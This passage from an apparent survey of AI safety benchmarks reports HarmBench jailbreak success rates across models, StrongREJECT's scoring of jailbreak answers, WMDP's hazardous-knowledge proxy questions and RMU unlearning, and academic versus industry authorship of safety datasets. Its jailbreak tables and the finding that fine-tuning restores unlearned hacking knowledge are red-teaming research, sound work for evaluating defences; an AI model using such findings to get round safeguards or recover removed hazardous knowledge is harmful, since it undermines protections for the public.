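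On about 600 answers that people had labelled, the trained grader agreed with them 93 percent of the time. The best earlier grader, which used GPT-4, agreed 88 percent of the time, and matching refusal keywords agreed 70 percent of the time. The researchers had used the same labelled answers to tune GPT-4's marking instructions, so the 93 percent may be slightly too high. They also tested the graders on three kinds of trick answer: a refusal followed by compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and harmful text about something else. The trained grader was right on at least 93 percent of each kind. Keyword matching was right on only 28 percent of the harmless paragraphs.

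If developers use the final grader while building an attack, the attack may end up exploiting the grader's errors instead of getting harmful output from the model. HarmBench therefore supplies a second grader for development, trained on a different base model. Its judgments match human judgments 89 percent of the time, and its errors only partly overlap with the final grader's.

### Attacks against models

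The first HarmBench study covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, including four that accept images. The table gives the percentage success rates for five of the attacks on text behaviours. A dash marks an attack and model with no result, usually because the attack needs access to the model's internal workings, which the company keeps private.

| Model | Human-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | TAP-T | AutoDAN |
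|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 32.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | 37.5 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 2.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 39.0 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 59.8 | 66.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 66.0 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 69.3 | 75.0 |
| Mistral 7B with R2D2 | 13.6 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 54.3 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6 | – | 33.0 | 58.5 | – |
| Claude 2 | 0.3 | – | 4.8 | 0.8 | – |

No attack worked against every model. AutoDAN had the highest success rate in the table, 75 percent against Zephyr, but it almost never succeeded against the smaller Llama 2. Mazeika and colleagues also concluded that every model was weak against at least one attack. That conclusion fits the open models better than Anthropic's Claude 2, against which no attack in the study succeeded more than 5 percent of the time. But Claude 2 came with filters that the researchers could not switch off, and they could not run several of the strongest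 attacks on it.

Larger models were no harder to attack. GCG's success rates were 32.5, 30.0 and 37.5 percent on the versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the pattern was similar in five other model families. Differences between families were much larger. Vicuna is Llama 2 trained further on chatbot conversations, and at 7 billion parameters GCG succeeded on it twice as often as on Meta's own version. Training therefore seems to matter far more than size. The exception was copyrighted text, which the largest models reproduced more of, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce it.

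The same paper introduces R2D2, a defence that trains a model to refuse while GCG keeps updating its attacks against it. The researchers applied it to Mistral 7B, the base model behind Zephyr. GCG succeeded 5.5 percent of the time on the resulting model, compared with 69.5 percent on Zephyr, but TAP-T still succeeded 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent on Zephyr. Testing R2D2 only against GCG would therefore have made it seem far more effective than it was. The training also reduced the model's general ability somewhat. It scored 6.0 on a conversation test, while a comparable model scored 6.5.

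Attacks succeeded more often on contextual behaviours than on standard ones. Against the smallest Llama 2 model, GCG had a success rate of 58 percent on contextual behaviours and 34.5 percent on standard ones. This is worrying because a search engine can't replace the model for contextual behaviours.

### StrongREJECT

A jailbreak can get a model to answer without producing anything useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43 percent against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Their benchmark, from UC Berkeley, scores how much an answer would help the person who asked.

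StrongREJECT has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, including disinformation, violence and non-violent crime. It uses prompts that leading models refused and that a person with internet access could answer within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check and safe to publish, but the prompts don't cover the rarest and most dangerous knowledge.

A language model, GPT-4o mini in the original study, reads each answer and records whether the model refused. It then marks the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and from 1 to 5 for how convincing it is. The program rescales both marks to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

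$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so any refusal scores 0. Older scoring, which looks only for refusals, gives the fake dentist's note with the piano keys the full 1. Under StrongREJECT, the note might get 4 out of 5 for being specific, since it names the day and the number of teeth, and 1 out of 5 for being convincing. The formula converts these marks to 0.75 and 0 and averages them, which gives a score of 0.375. That is arguably still generous for a note that no employer would believe. Because of the averaging, an entirely unconvincing answer can still score as much as 0.5.

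To test the scoring, Souly and colleagues applied 17 kinds of jailbreak to 60 of the prompts and paid five people to rate 1,361 model answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than the human raters on average, while StrongREJECT and HarmBench's trained grader scored them only about 0.01 higher. Keyword matching's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank less useful jailbreaks higher. StrongREJECT's correlation was 0.85 and HarmBench's was 0.82. HarmBench's close agreement with the human raters is good evidence for its grader, because another team tested it on a different set of answers.

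HarmBench's grader gives full marks to a clumsy attempt at a harmful task, which suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training holds. StrongREJECT's grader gives such an attempt a low score. This is a better measure of the danger from that particular model, but a low score can result from either strong safeguards or weak abilities.

With this scoring, most jailbreaks looked much less impressive. Of 37 that Souly and colleagues tried on GPT-4o, only two averaged more than 0.5. However, an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each prompt would have averaged 0.95.

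The researchers suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. They applied the same jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, and to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks most effective at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. Stronger models seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for the more capable Opus 4.6.

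### WMDP's proxy questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. At the time, the leading companies were already testing their models for weapons knowledge, but privately and on a few narrow scenarios. Outside researchers who wanted to remove dangerous knowledge from a model had no common test of whether they had succeeded.

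A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would itself help attackers. WMDP therefore tests closely related knowledge, such as what an attacker would have to learn first or one component of a larger task. This approach relies on the two kinds of knowledge going together, so that a model that loses one also loses the other.

The questions are multiple choice because such a test takes few resources to run and needs no expert to grade the answers. Each has four options, A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

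| Field | Questions | GPT-4's score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 82.2% |
| Computer security | 1,987 | 55.3% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 64.7% |

Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's 3,668 questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, or over $54 each. They first set out the stages of an attack in each field, then wrote questions about those stages. More than 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses in software and preparing to exploit them, and many of these require the model to interpret code or network data. The cybersecurity questions are closer to a test of skill than the biology questions are, which may be one reason GPT-4 did worse on them.

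At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more experts screen each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and took legal advice on US export controls. The Center for AI Safety's web page about the first release, *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157 questions, so the earliest published scores may come from a different set.

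### Unlearning

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the model and a jailbreak can bring it out. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge. Li and colleagues tested WMDP with their own unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU).

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. RMU retrains the model so that these numbers become useless for hazardous text and stay the same for everything else. In simplified form, the training minimises

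$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{hazardous})-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{ordinary})-h_{\text{old}}(\text{ordinary})\rVert^2$$

where $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the representations before and after retraining. The first term pulls the representation of hazardous text towards $c\,u$, a large step in a random direction, so that later parts of the model can do little with it. The second term penalises any change in how the model represents ordinary text, for which the team used Wikipedia articles. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

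The researchers trained on scientific papers for biology, including those the experts had used to write WMDP's questions, and on documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for computer security. They did not train on the questions themselves. They left the chemistry knowledge in place because they were less sure that removing it was worth the damage to general ability. The table gives scores in percent before and after RMU. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

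| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. Three older methods tested on Zephyr removed less of the biology knowledge and did more general damage. But RMU was not very precise, and it also removed knowledge with legitimate uses. Yi's score on MMLU's virology questions dropped from 57.2 to 22.3 percent, and its score on computer security dropped from 84 to 46 percent.

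Li and colleagues also used unlearning to test whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. The result supports using the proxy, but the test covered only biology and one small model.

It is less clear that the knowledge was gone. The researchers could not recover it by examining the model's internal representations, and an attack program that had quickly got answers from the original Yi failed on the retrained one, though they tried it on only two prompts. But when they took another model retrained with RMU and trained it further on hacking texts, its score on the security questions recovered. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public, so RMU offers more protection for models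 that companies keep on their own servers.

### Knowledge and the ability to cause harm

To build a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge. Critics of knowledge tests often argue that the first three are the real obstacles. Li and colleagues reply that these obstacles may shrink as laboratories become more automated and easier to hire, and that some knowledge helps people get around a shortage of equipment or materials. They also argue that knowing about a more dangerous threat raises the expected damage even if most attempts fail for other reasons.

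These are good reasons to measure knowledge, but, as the paper acknowledges, a WMDP score is not an estimate of risk. The paper treats a low score as evidence that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help, and a high score as inconclusive, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A developer might respond to a high score with more thorough tests, such as red-teaming with biosecurity experts. The paper also notes that models may have memorised many of the biology answers, since the experts drew on open-access papers that were probably in the training data.

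### Where the tests stand in 2026

WMDP is still in use, but its biology section no longer separates strong models well. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, gives scores for four open models, ranging from 78.1 to 86.4 percent in biology and from 64.6 to 76.5 percent in chemistry. The top two biology scores were 0.1 points apart, with a margin of error of nearly two points. All four models scored in a range that is inconclusive by the paper's reasoning.

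The test remains more useful for unlearning, where researchers look for a lower score. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a lower score is only a proxy and does not prove that the model has lost the ability. The review lists WMDP alongside newer biology tests that are closer to practical work. One of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems in laboratory experiments. A frontier model answered 43.8 percent of the test's questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for human experts.

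HarmBench's behaviours have stayed useful longer than its attacks. Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, perhaps because developers had trained the newer models against it. A model can therefore resist the original attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Researchers now often combine HarmBench's requests with their own attacks. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for example, builds an adaptive test from 200 HarmBench behaviours, 285 StrongREJECT prompts and others. Stanford's description of HarmBench as "saturated" fits the plain requests in HELM better than it fits tests that add new attacks.

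StrongREJECT is also still used, mainly for its scoring. OpenAI reported its o3 model's results on it, calling it an "academic jailbreak benchmark". *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) counts any score above 0 as a failure and a score of 0.5 or more as a serious one. The dentist's note, at 0.375, would be a failure but not a serious one. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders with human labels and found that StrongREJECT was one of the two most accurate and that HarmBench's grader was still competitive.

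Grading remains hard in a newer standard test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). Its graders, chosen as the best available combination of models, passed 16.4 percent of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones as harmful. The benchmark therefore grades each system against a fixed reference system and warns against treating its rates of unsafe answers as precise.

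## What share of safety benchmarks comes from universities

Roughly half to four-fifths of AI safety benchmarks come from academia, depending on whether one counts teams with both university and company researchers. The best evidence is *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which found 144 open datasets released by December 2024. Of these, 69 had authors only from universities or non-profits, 45 had authors from both universities and companies, and 30 came from companies alone.

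### Four counting rules

A benchmark might have four authors: a doctoral student (listed first), her professor, and two researchers at a company. Whether this benchmark is academic depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | What counts as academic | The example |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | Every author is at a university | 0 |
| Any author | At least one author is at a university | 1 |
| Lead author | The first author is at a university | 1 |
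| Fractional credit | The share of authors who are at universities | 0.5 |

If benchmark $i$ has $n_i$ authors and $a_i$ of them are academics, it adds $a_i/n_i$ to the fractional total. Over any set of benchmarks, that total lies between two of the others:

$$\text{all-authors total}\;\le\;\sum_i \frac{a_i}{n_i}\;\le\;\text{any-author total}$$

An academic-only benchmark adds 1 to all three totals, and an industry-only benchmark adds 0. A mixed benchmark adds 0 to the left total, a fraction to the middle one and 1 to the right one. The lead-author total falls within the same limits. These limits are useful because reviews usually report only how many benchmarks are academic-only, mixed and industry-only. These counts are enough to calculate the limits, but not the lead-author or fractional share.

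Each rule suits a different question. The all-authors rule measures how much universities produce without company researchers, but a single company co-author among twenty disqualifies a benchmark. The any-author rule measures how often universities take part, but a student who helped for one summer counts as much as a whole department. The lead-author rule is a fair guide to who did the work, since the first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of it. It is a weaker guide to who directed the project, because the senior researcher is often listed last. Fractional credit counts every author but treats their contributions as equal, which they rarely are on a paper with fifty authors.

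*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead marks a reference as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. The benchmark in the example would not get the label, because exactly half of its authors are at a company.

The rule also affects which organisations appear to lead the field. Suppose a company has authors on 100 safety papers but leads 20, while a university has authors on 60 and leads 45. The company ranks first if every affiliation counts, and the university ranks first if only the lead author's does. Large AI companies tend to gain from counting every affiliation, because their researchers often join or advise projects that other people lead.

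### Non-profits, start-ups and people with two jobs

TruthfulQA counts as a university benchmark under the any-author and lead-author rules because its first author was at Oxford. It fails the all-authors rule because one co-author was at OpenAI, and it gets two-thirds of a point under fractional credit.

HarmBench is harder to classify. Its first author, Mantas Mazeika, was at the University of Illinois, and other authors were at Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley. Several more, including the last author, Dan Hendrycks, were at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit he directs. One author was at Microsoft. Under the lead-author rule, HarmBench counts as Illinois's, although the non-profit had at least as much to do with the project. The Microsoft author makes HarmBench mixed rather than fully academic, and without that author it would pass the all-authors rule only if non-profits count as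 academic.

WMDP raises the same problem on a larger scale, with dozens of authors from universities, the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI and other organisations. Its first author, Nathaniel Li, had ties to both UC Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety. Author lists also omit funding, so counting affiliations cannot show who paid for WMDP's expensive questions.

The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, affects the totals more than any other non-profit. It resembles a university department in that it publishes its work openly and shares many researchers with the University of Washington. But it also employs full-time research staff, trains its own language models, and does not award degrees. Röttger and colleagues count it with the universities.

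Some benchmarks are hard to classify as academic or industrial. Gray Swan is a start-up that sells security testing for AI, but its founders include Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who are professors at Carnegie Mellon. Their papers count as academic or industrial depending on which affiliation they list, and if they list both, the reviewer has to choose. MLCommons, which runs the jailbreak benchmark with the unreliable graders, is a non-profit consortium whose members include companies and universities.

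People also change jobs, so an affiliation on a paper may not show where the author learned to build tests or where they went afterwards. Two of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed had substantial experience in both universities and companies, but the study lists only where they worked at the time.

The two large reviews that record authorship do not allow a strict count of university work, because neither reports non-profits separately.

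### The 144 open safety datasets

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues listed 44 datasets they already knew about on a website. They advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. The team then found another 49 by checking the references in the papers behind these 95 datasets and behind each new dataset they found. They did not rely on a keyword search for terms such as "language model", "safety" and "dataset", which returns thousands of results but misses many tests of bias or toxicity whose papers never mention safety.

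The review covers text datasets that anyone could download from GitHub or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Its broad definition of safety includes social bias, toxic language, harmful instructions, moral values and jailbreaks, but leaves out general tests of ability and most tests of factual accuracy. Two of the four researchers checked each candidate dataset. The final search was on December 17, 2024.

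Nine new datasets appeared from 2018 to 2020, 16 in 2021, 17 in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Because 2023 and 2024 account for 71 percent of the total, the authorship figures mostly describe the period after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Authors | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and non-profits only | 69 | 47.9% |
| Universities and companies | 45 | 31.3% |
| Companies only | 30 | 20.8% |

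With non-profits included, the all-authors share is 48 percent and the any-author share is 79 percent. The fractional share must lie between them, and would be 64 percent if academics made up half of the average mixed team. Under the any-author rule, most safety datasets also involve companies, since 75 of the 144, or 52 percent, had at least one company author.

The review also lists the organisations with authors on the most datasets.

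| University or non-profit | Datasets | Company | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 15 | Meta | 13 |
| Allen Institute for AI | 15 | Anthropic | 9 |
| UC Berkeley | 14 | Microsoft | 7 |
| University of Washington | 13 | Google | 6 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 12 | Alibaba | 4 |

These numbers count every affiliation of every author, so a dataset from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute appears in both rows. A few American institutions dominate, while 101 of the 156 organisations represented contributed to only one dataset.

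If all 15 of the Allen Institute's datasets were in the group without company authors, removing them from it would reduce the group from 69 datasets to 54, and its share from 48 to 38 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, since some of the 15 may have had company co-authors and so already belong to the mixed group. Removing the other non-profits would lower the share further, but the amount cannot be calculated from the published totals.

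The search method may also have affected the result. The team started with 44 datasets it already knew, and three of its four researchers were at Bocconi University in Milan. Bocconi has authors on 11 of the datasets, more than Oxford, Tsinghua or any other institution outside the United States. Bocconi is a centre of research on this subject, but people also know their colleagues' work best. Following references would then favour datasets that the same circle of researchers tends to cite. The team accepts that it probably missed some datasets, but the omissions could have either raised or lowered the academic share.

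Not all the datasets in this review are benchmarks. Their creators intended 112 of the 144 only for evaluation, and most of the rest at least partly for training models. The review does not give authorship separately for the 112. It also gives every dataset equal weight, although the smallest has 40 manually written prompts and the largest has 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program generated from a survey of people's values.

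Authorship also shows only who assembled a dataset, and the items may have come from elsewhere. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 24 drew partly on older datasets and 10 drew on them entirely. QHarm, a set of harmful questions, has a first author at Stanford, but its questions all come from data that Anthropic released in 2022. HELM Safety is a Stanford benchmark, but one of its five tests is Anthropic's red-teaming data. Language models, most often versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, generated all the items in 21 of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024. Under all four rules, a dataset generated this way still counts as fully academic if a university team assembled it.

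Companies' role has also changed. Datasets covering many kinds of harm first became common in 2022, and Röttger and colleagues attribute this trend to industry, particularly to two datasets from Anthropic and two from Meta. Many later academic tests built on that work. In a total for 2018 to 2024, each of these early datasets counts the same as any of the dozens that followed.

### The Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks

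Bean and colleagues looked at language-model benchmarks of all kinds, not just those for safety. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then picked out 522 that seemed to introduce a new benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these, kept 445, and recorded what kind of organisation the authors came from.

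| Authors | Number | Share of all codes |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 230 | 50.8% |
| Academia and industry | 186 | 41.1% |
| Industry | 33 | 7.3% |
| Other | 4 | 0.9% |

The numbers add up to 453, eight more than the number of benchmarks, and the codebook contains no explanation. Reviewers could choose only one answer to this question, so papers with two labels are probably not the cause. Answers to other questions add up to as many as 455. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to check consistency, and some of the second reviews may have stayed in the totals.

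The eight extra records hardly affect the result. The true academic share would be 49.9 percent (222 of 445) if all eight were in the academic group, and 51.7 percent (230 of 445) if none were.

Disagreement among the reviewers is a bigger problem. Two people coding the same paper agreed on authorship only 73 percent of the time, which is surprisingly low for information that usually appears on the first page. Researchers with two employers and organisations such as the Allen Institute are a likely reason. Only four records have the code "other", so reviewers must have put most non-profits and government institutes under academia or industry, and they may not have agreed on which.

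Academics alone produced similar shares in the two reviews, 48 percent of safety datasets and 51 percent of benchmarks in general. The reviews differ more on how many had at least one academic contributor, with 79 percent of the safety datasets and 92 percent of the benchmarks in the Oxford-led review. They also differ more on company-only work, which made up 21 percent of the safety datasets and 7 percent of the Oxford-led review's benchmarks.

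One explanation is that Bean and colleagues included only papers accepted by major conferences. University researchers need such papers for their careers, whereas a company can release a dataset with just a blog post. The review of safety datasets included 28 that had appeared only with a preprint, a paper that has not been through peer review, and four that had appeared only with a blog post. A review of conference papers would have missed these 32 datasets, which make up 22 percent of the total.

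The search terms may also have affected the result. The Oxford-led review included only papers with the word "benchmark" in the title or abstract. Some company releases, such as Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, are datasets that others later turned into benchmarks.

The two reviews also cover different subjects. Only 8.1 percent of the 445 benchmarks were about alignment, the main category closest to safety. The rest tested things like reasoning and writing code. Companies may publish a larger share of safety tests than of other tests, perhaps to show customers and governments that they take safety seriously, but the reviews differ in too many other ways to show whether this is true. In both reviews, about half of the public tests came from teams without company authors.

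### Thirteen well-known tests

Most safety datasets get little use, so a count of all of them may be a poor guide to the tests that matter. Two lists provide a rough selection of the better-known ones. Röttger and colleagues identify the five open datasets that companies most often reported when they released leading models, and Stanford HAI tracks nine tests of responsible AI in its 2026 AI Index. BBQ is on both lists, so together they contain thirteen tests.

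RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test whether models produce toxic text. Cybench tests models on hacking exercises. Toxic WildChat uses the toxic part of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to persuade another model to give it money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a particular word without the second model detecting that aim.

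The table uses the strict form of the four rules. Authors with a university post count as academics even if they also work elsewhere, but authors who work only at a non-profit do not. The fractions are approximate.

| Test | Authors' organisations | All | Any | Lead | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Oxford, OpenAI | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| BBQ | New York University | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
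| Anthropic Red Team | Anthropic | No | No | No | 0 |
| ToxiGen | MIT, Washington, Carnegie Mellon, Allen Institute, Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Washington, Allen Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| HarmBench | Illinois, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Center for AI Safety, Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| WMDP | Berkeley and other universities, Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
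| StrongREJECT | Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Cybench | Stanford | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Toxic WildChat | Cornell, Southern California, Washington, Allen Institute | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| SimpleQA | OpenAI | No | No | No | 0 |
| MakeMePay | OpenAI | No | No | No | 0 |
| MakeMeSay | OpenAI | No | No | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **9** | **9** | **About 7** |

Of the thirteen tests, universities produced four (31 percent) without outside authors and took part in nine (69 percent). If credit for joint tests is split, their share is about half. All nine had an academic first author, although WMDP's first author, who was affiliated with both a university and the Center for AI Safety, counts only because of the university affiliation. In this group, companies mostly took part in joint projects with universities as partners and did not lead them.

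Counting non-profits as academic adds only Toxic WildChat to the benchmarks whose authors are all academic, raising the total from four to five. HarmBench and WMDP stay mixed because they also have company authors. RealToxicityPrompts is already among the four because its Allen Institute authors were also at the University of Washington. If authors had to work only at a university, it would not qualify, and the total would fall from four to three.

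Companies alone made four of the thirteen tests, a larger share than in the review of 144 datasets. Three of the four are OpenAI's, and two of those are similar persuasion games that OpenAI published in its own collection of tests. Leaving out these two games would raise the any-author share from 69 to 82 percent. With so few tests, one choice about what to include can change the share this much, so the table is more useful for seeing how particular tests came about than for estimating a percentage.

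It is also safer to call these tests "well-known" than "widely used", because Stanford HAI found that most developers of leading models did not report results on most of its nine tests. The newest tests in the table date from 2024, and the five from the older list all date from 2022 or earlier, so the table cannot show who made the most important tests of the past two years.

### Tests that companies keep private

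Both reviews cover only public work, and companies have the most reason to keep their tests private. Keeping a test private limits contamination and avoids revealing the weaknesses a developer is worried about. University researchers have less reason for secrecy, since they usually need publications and hope others will use their work.

There is good evidence that private testing is common. In Li and colleagues' interviews, participants from companies said they evaluated safety with red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback, not published benchmarks. Five interviews cannot show how typical this is, but the review of 144 datasets found that 11 of the 16 model releases that reported safety results used undisclosed company data. Stanford HAI also notes that leading developers run internal evaluations but rarely report them in a form that outsiders can compare.

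A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If companies had $H$ private safety datasets in addition to the 144 public ones, the academic shares would be

$$\text{all-authors share}=\frac{69}{144+H}\qquad\text{any-author share}=\frac{114}{144+H}$$

With 84 private datasets, the any-author share would fall from 79 to 50 percent, and the all-authors share from 48 to 30 percent. Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of $H$. Five companies with 17 private datasets each would reach 84, which does not seem far-fetched. But a private "dataset" might be a few dozen prompts that an engineer wrote in an afternoon, and university researchers have unpublished tests of that kind too.

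The figures of 48 and 79 percent therefore describe only public safety datasets, and they overstate the academic share of all safety testing by an unknown amount. The public share still matters to regulators, journalists and rival laboratories, because they cannot run tests that companies keep private. Universities are the largest source of the tests these outsiders can use.

### Citations

A count of datasets gives influential and forgotten tests equal weight. Citations are an alternative measure, and companies lead on them for safety research as a whole. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) summarises a study of 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities and research institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for work on safety and reliability than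 any of the universities.

The study split each paper's citations among its authors' institutions, so if a quarter of the authors were at Stanford, Stanford received a quarter of the citations. The companies' lead therefore doesn't come from getting full credit for papers on which they had only one author.

Other choices in the study did help the companies. It combined Google and DeepMind into one organisation but kept each university separate. It compared institutions individually, so it shows that Anthropic is ahead of each university in the sample, but not that companies as a group are ahead of universities as a group. It also included no universities outside the United States, so OpenAI would get a third of the citations for TruthfulQA, and Oxford's two-thirds would not be counted.

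Most importantly, "safety and reliability" covers much more than benchmarks. It also includes methods for training models to follow instructions and attempts to understand how models work internally. Companies have large advantages in both areas because they own the biggest models and the computers to train them. A company could therefore lead the citation table without having published any benchmarks.

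*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), however, found no significant difference in citation rates between safety benchmarks with and without company authors (p = 0.834). A gap at least as large as the one observed would be very likely to arise by chance alone. The study examined 31 benchmarks that appeared between November 2022 and November 2024, covering jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It measured citations per day since release, excluding self-citations.

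Author fame was much more closely tied to citations. Chu and colleagues compared each benchmark's citation rate with the highest h-index on its team, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written, and found a correlation of 0.71. Benchmarks whose code ran without changes also had significantly more citations than those with no accessible code. A benchmark from a well-known professor with working code may therefore be cited as often as one from a large company, though 31 benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either.

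Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a benchmark is used. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists AdvBench, the older set of harmful requests, with more than 2,600 citations. The paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced GCG, the attack program, and many of those citations are probably for the attack. The paper had authors from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind, among others, so dividing the credit would raise all the earlier problems. A company can also use a benchmark privately every day without citing it.

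### Counts for 2025 and 2026

A search found no similar count of authors for 2025 and 2026. Both large reviews stop in 2024, and enough new benchmarks have come out since then that the shares could have changed.

Solanke's catalogue comes closest in coverage. It lists 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026 and summarises their languages, places of publication and upkeep, but not the types of organisation behind them. In Solanke's count, new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18 percent in 2024 and dropped more steeply in 2025, whereas in their earlier review Röttger and colleagues recorded a rise of 37 percent in 2024 and expected 2025 to set another record. Solanke interprets the fall as the end of an initial rush. It could also mean that the catalogue is slower to pick up recent work, a common problem for lists that depend on people noticing new papers.

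Researchers still appear interested in making benchmarks. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify about 66,000 papers from leading conferences between 2023 and 2026, and identified 6,181, or about 9 percent, whose main contribution was a new benchmark, dataset or test environment. The study is about how well benchmarks reflect work inside organisations, so it does not separate out safety benchmarks or report who wrote the papers. But a researcher could select the safety benchmarks from such a list and record the affiliations to get a count that runs almost to the present.

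Such a count would still miss tests that never appear at a conference, and would need more categories than the older reviews had, including one for government institutes. Bean and colleagues' review, for example, lists the UK AI Security Institute among its affiliations.

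## The argument that evaluation design suits universities

The large academic share of public safety benchmarks could mean that universities are good at making tests. It could also mean that they have few other ways to take part in a field where companies train the leading models. The argument that evaluation design suits universities has five premises:

1. Building a test costs far less than training a model.
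2. Universities have the experts that good tests require.
3. Academic careers reward people who make new benchmarks.
4. Academics have less stake in the results than companies do.
5. Academics can reach the models they want to test.

### The cost of building a test and of running it

No university can match what frontier labs spend on models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The final run is also a small part of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs for released models. Even MiniMax and Z.ai, two much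 smaller Chinese companies, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing in a year.

A question set is very cheap compared with the computing that a leading AI company uses. WMDP's expert-written questions cost a little over $200,000. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $200,000 every two minutes and 40 seconds.

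Language models have made test items even cheaper to write. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of agents that write research reports, has 144 cases that Claude Opus 4.8 generated for $1,611, or about $11 each, compared with over $54 for a WMDP question. The full cost was higher because the team generated 720 cases and kept a fifth of them. At the same rate, all 720 would have cost about $8,000, and neither total includes the researchers' time.

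The tester also has to run the test, so the full cost of a study is

$$\text{total cost}=B+M\times R\times c$$

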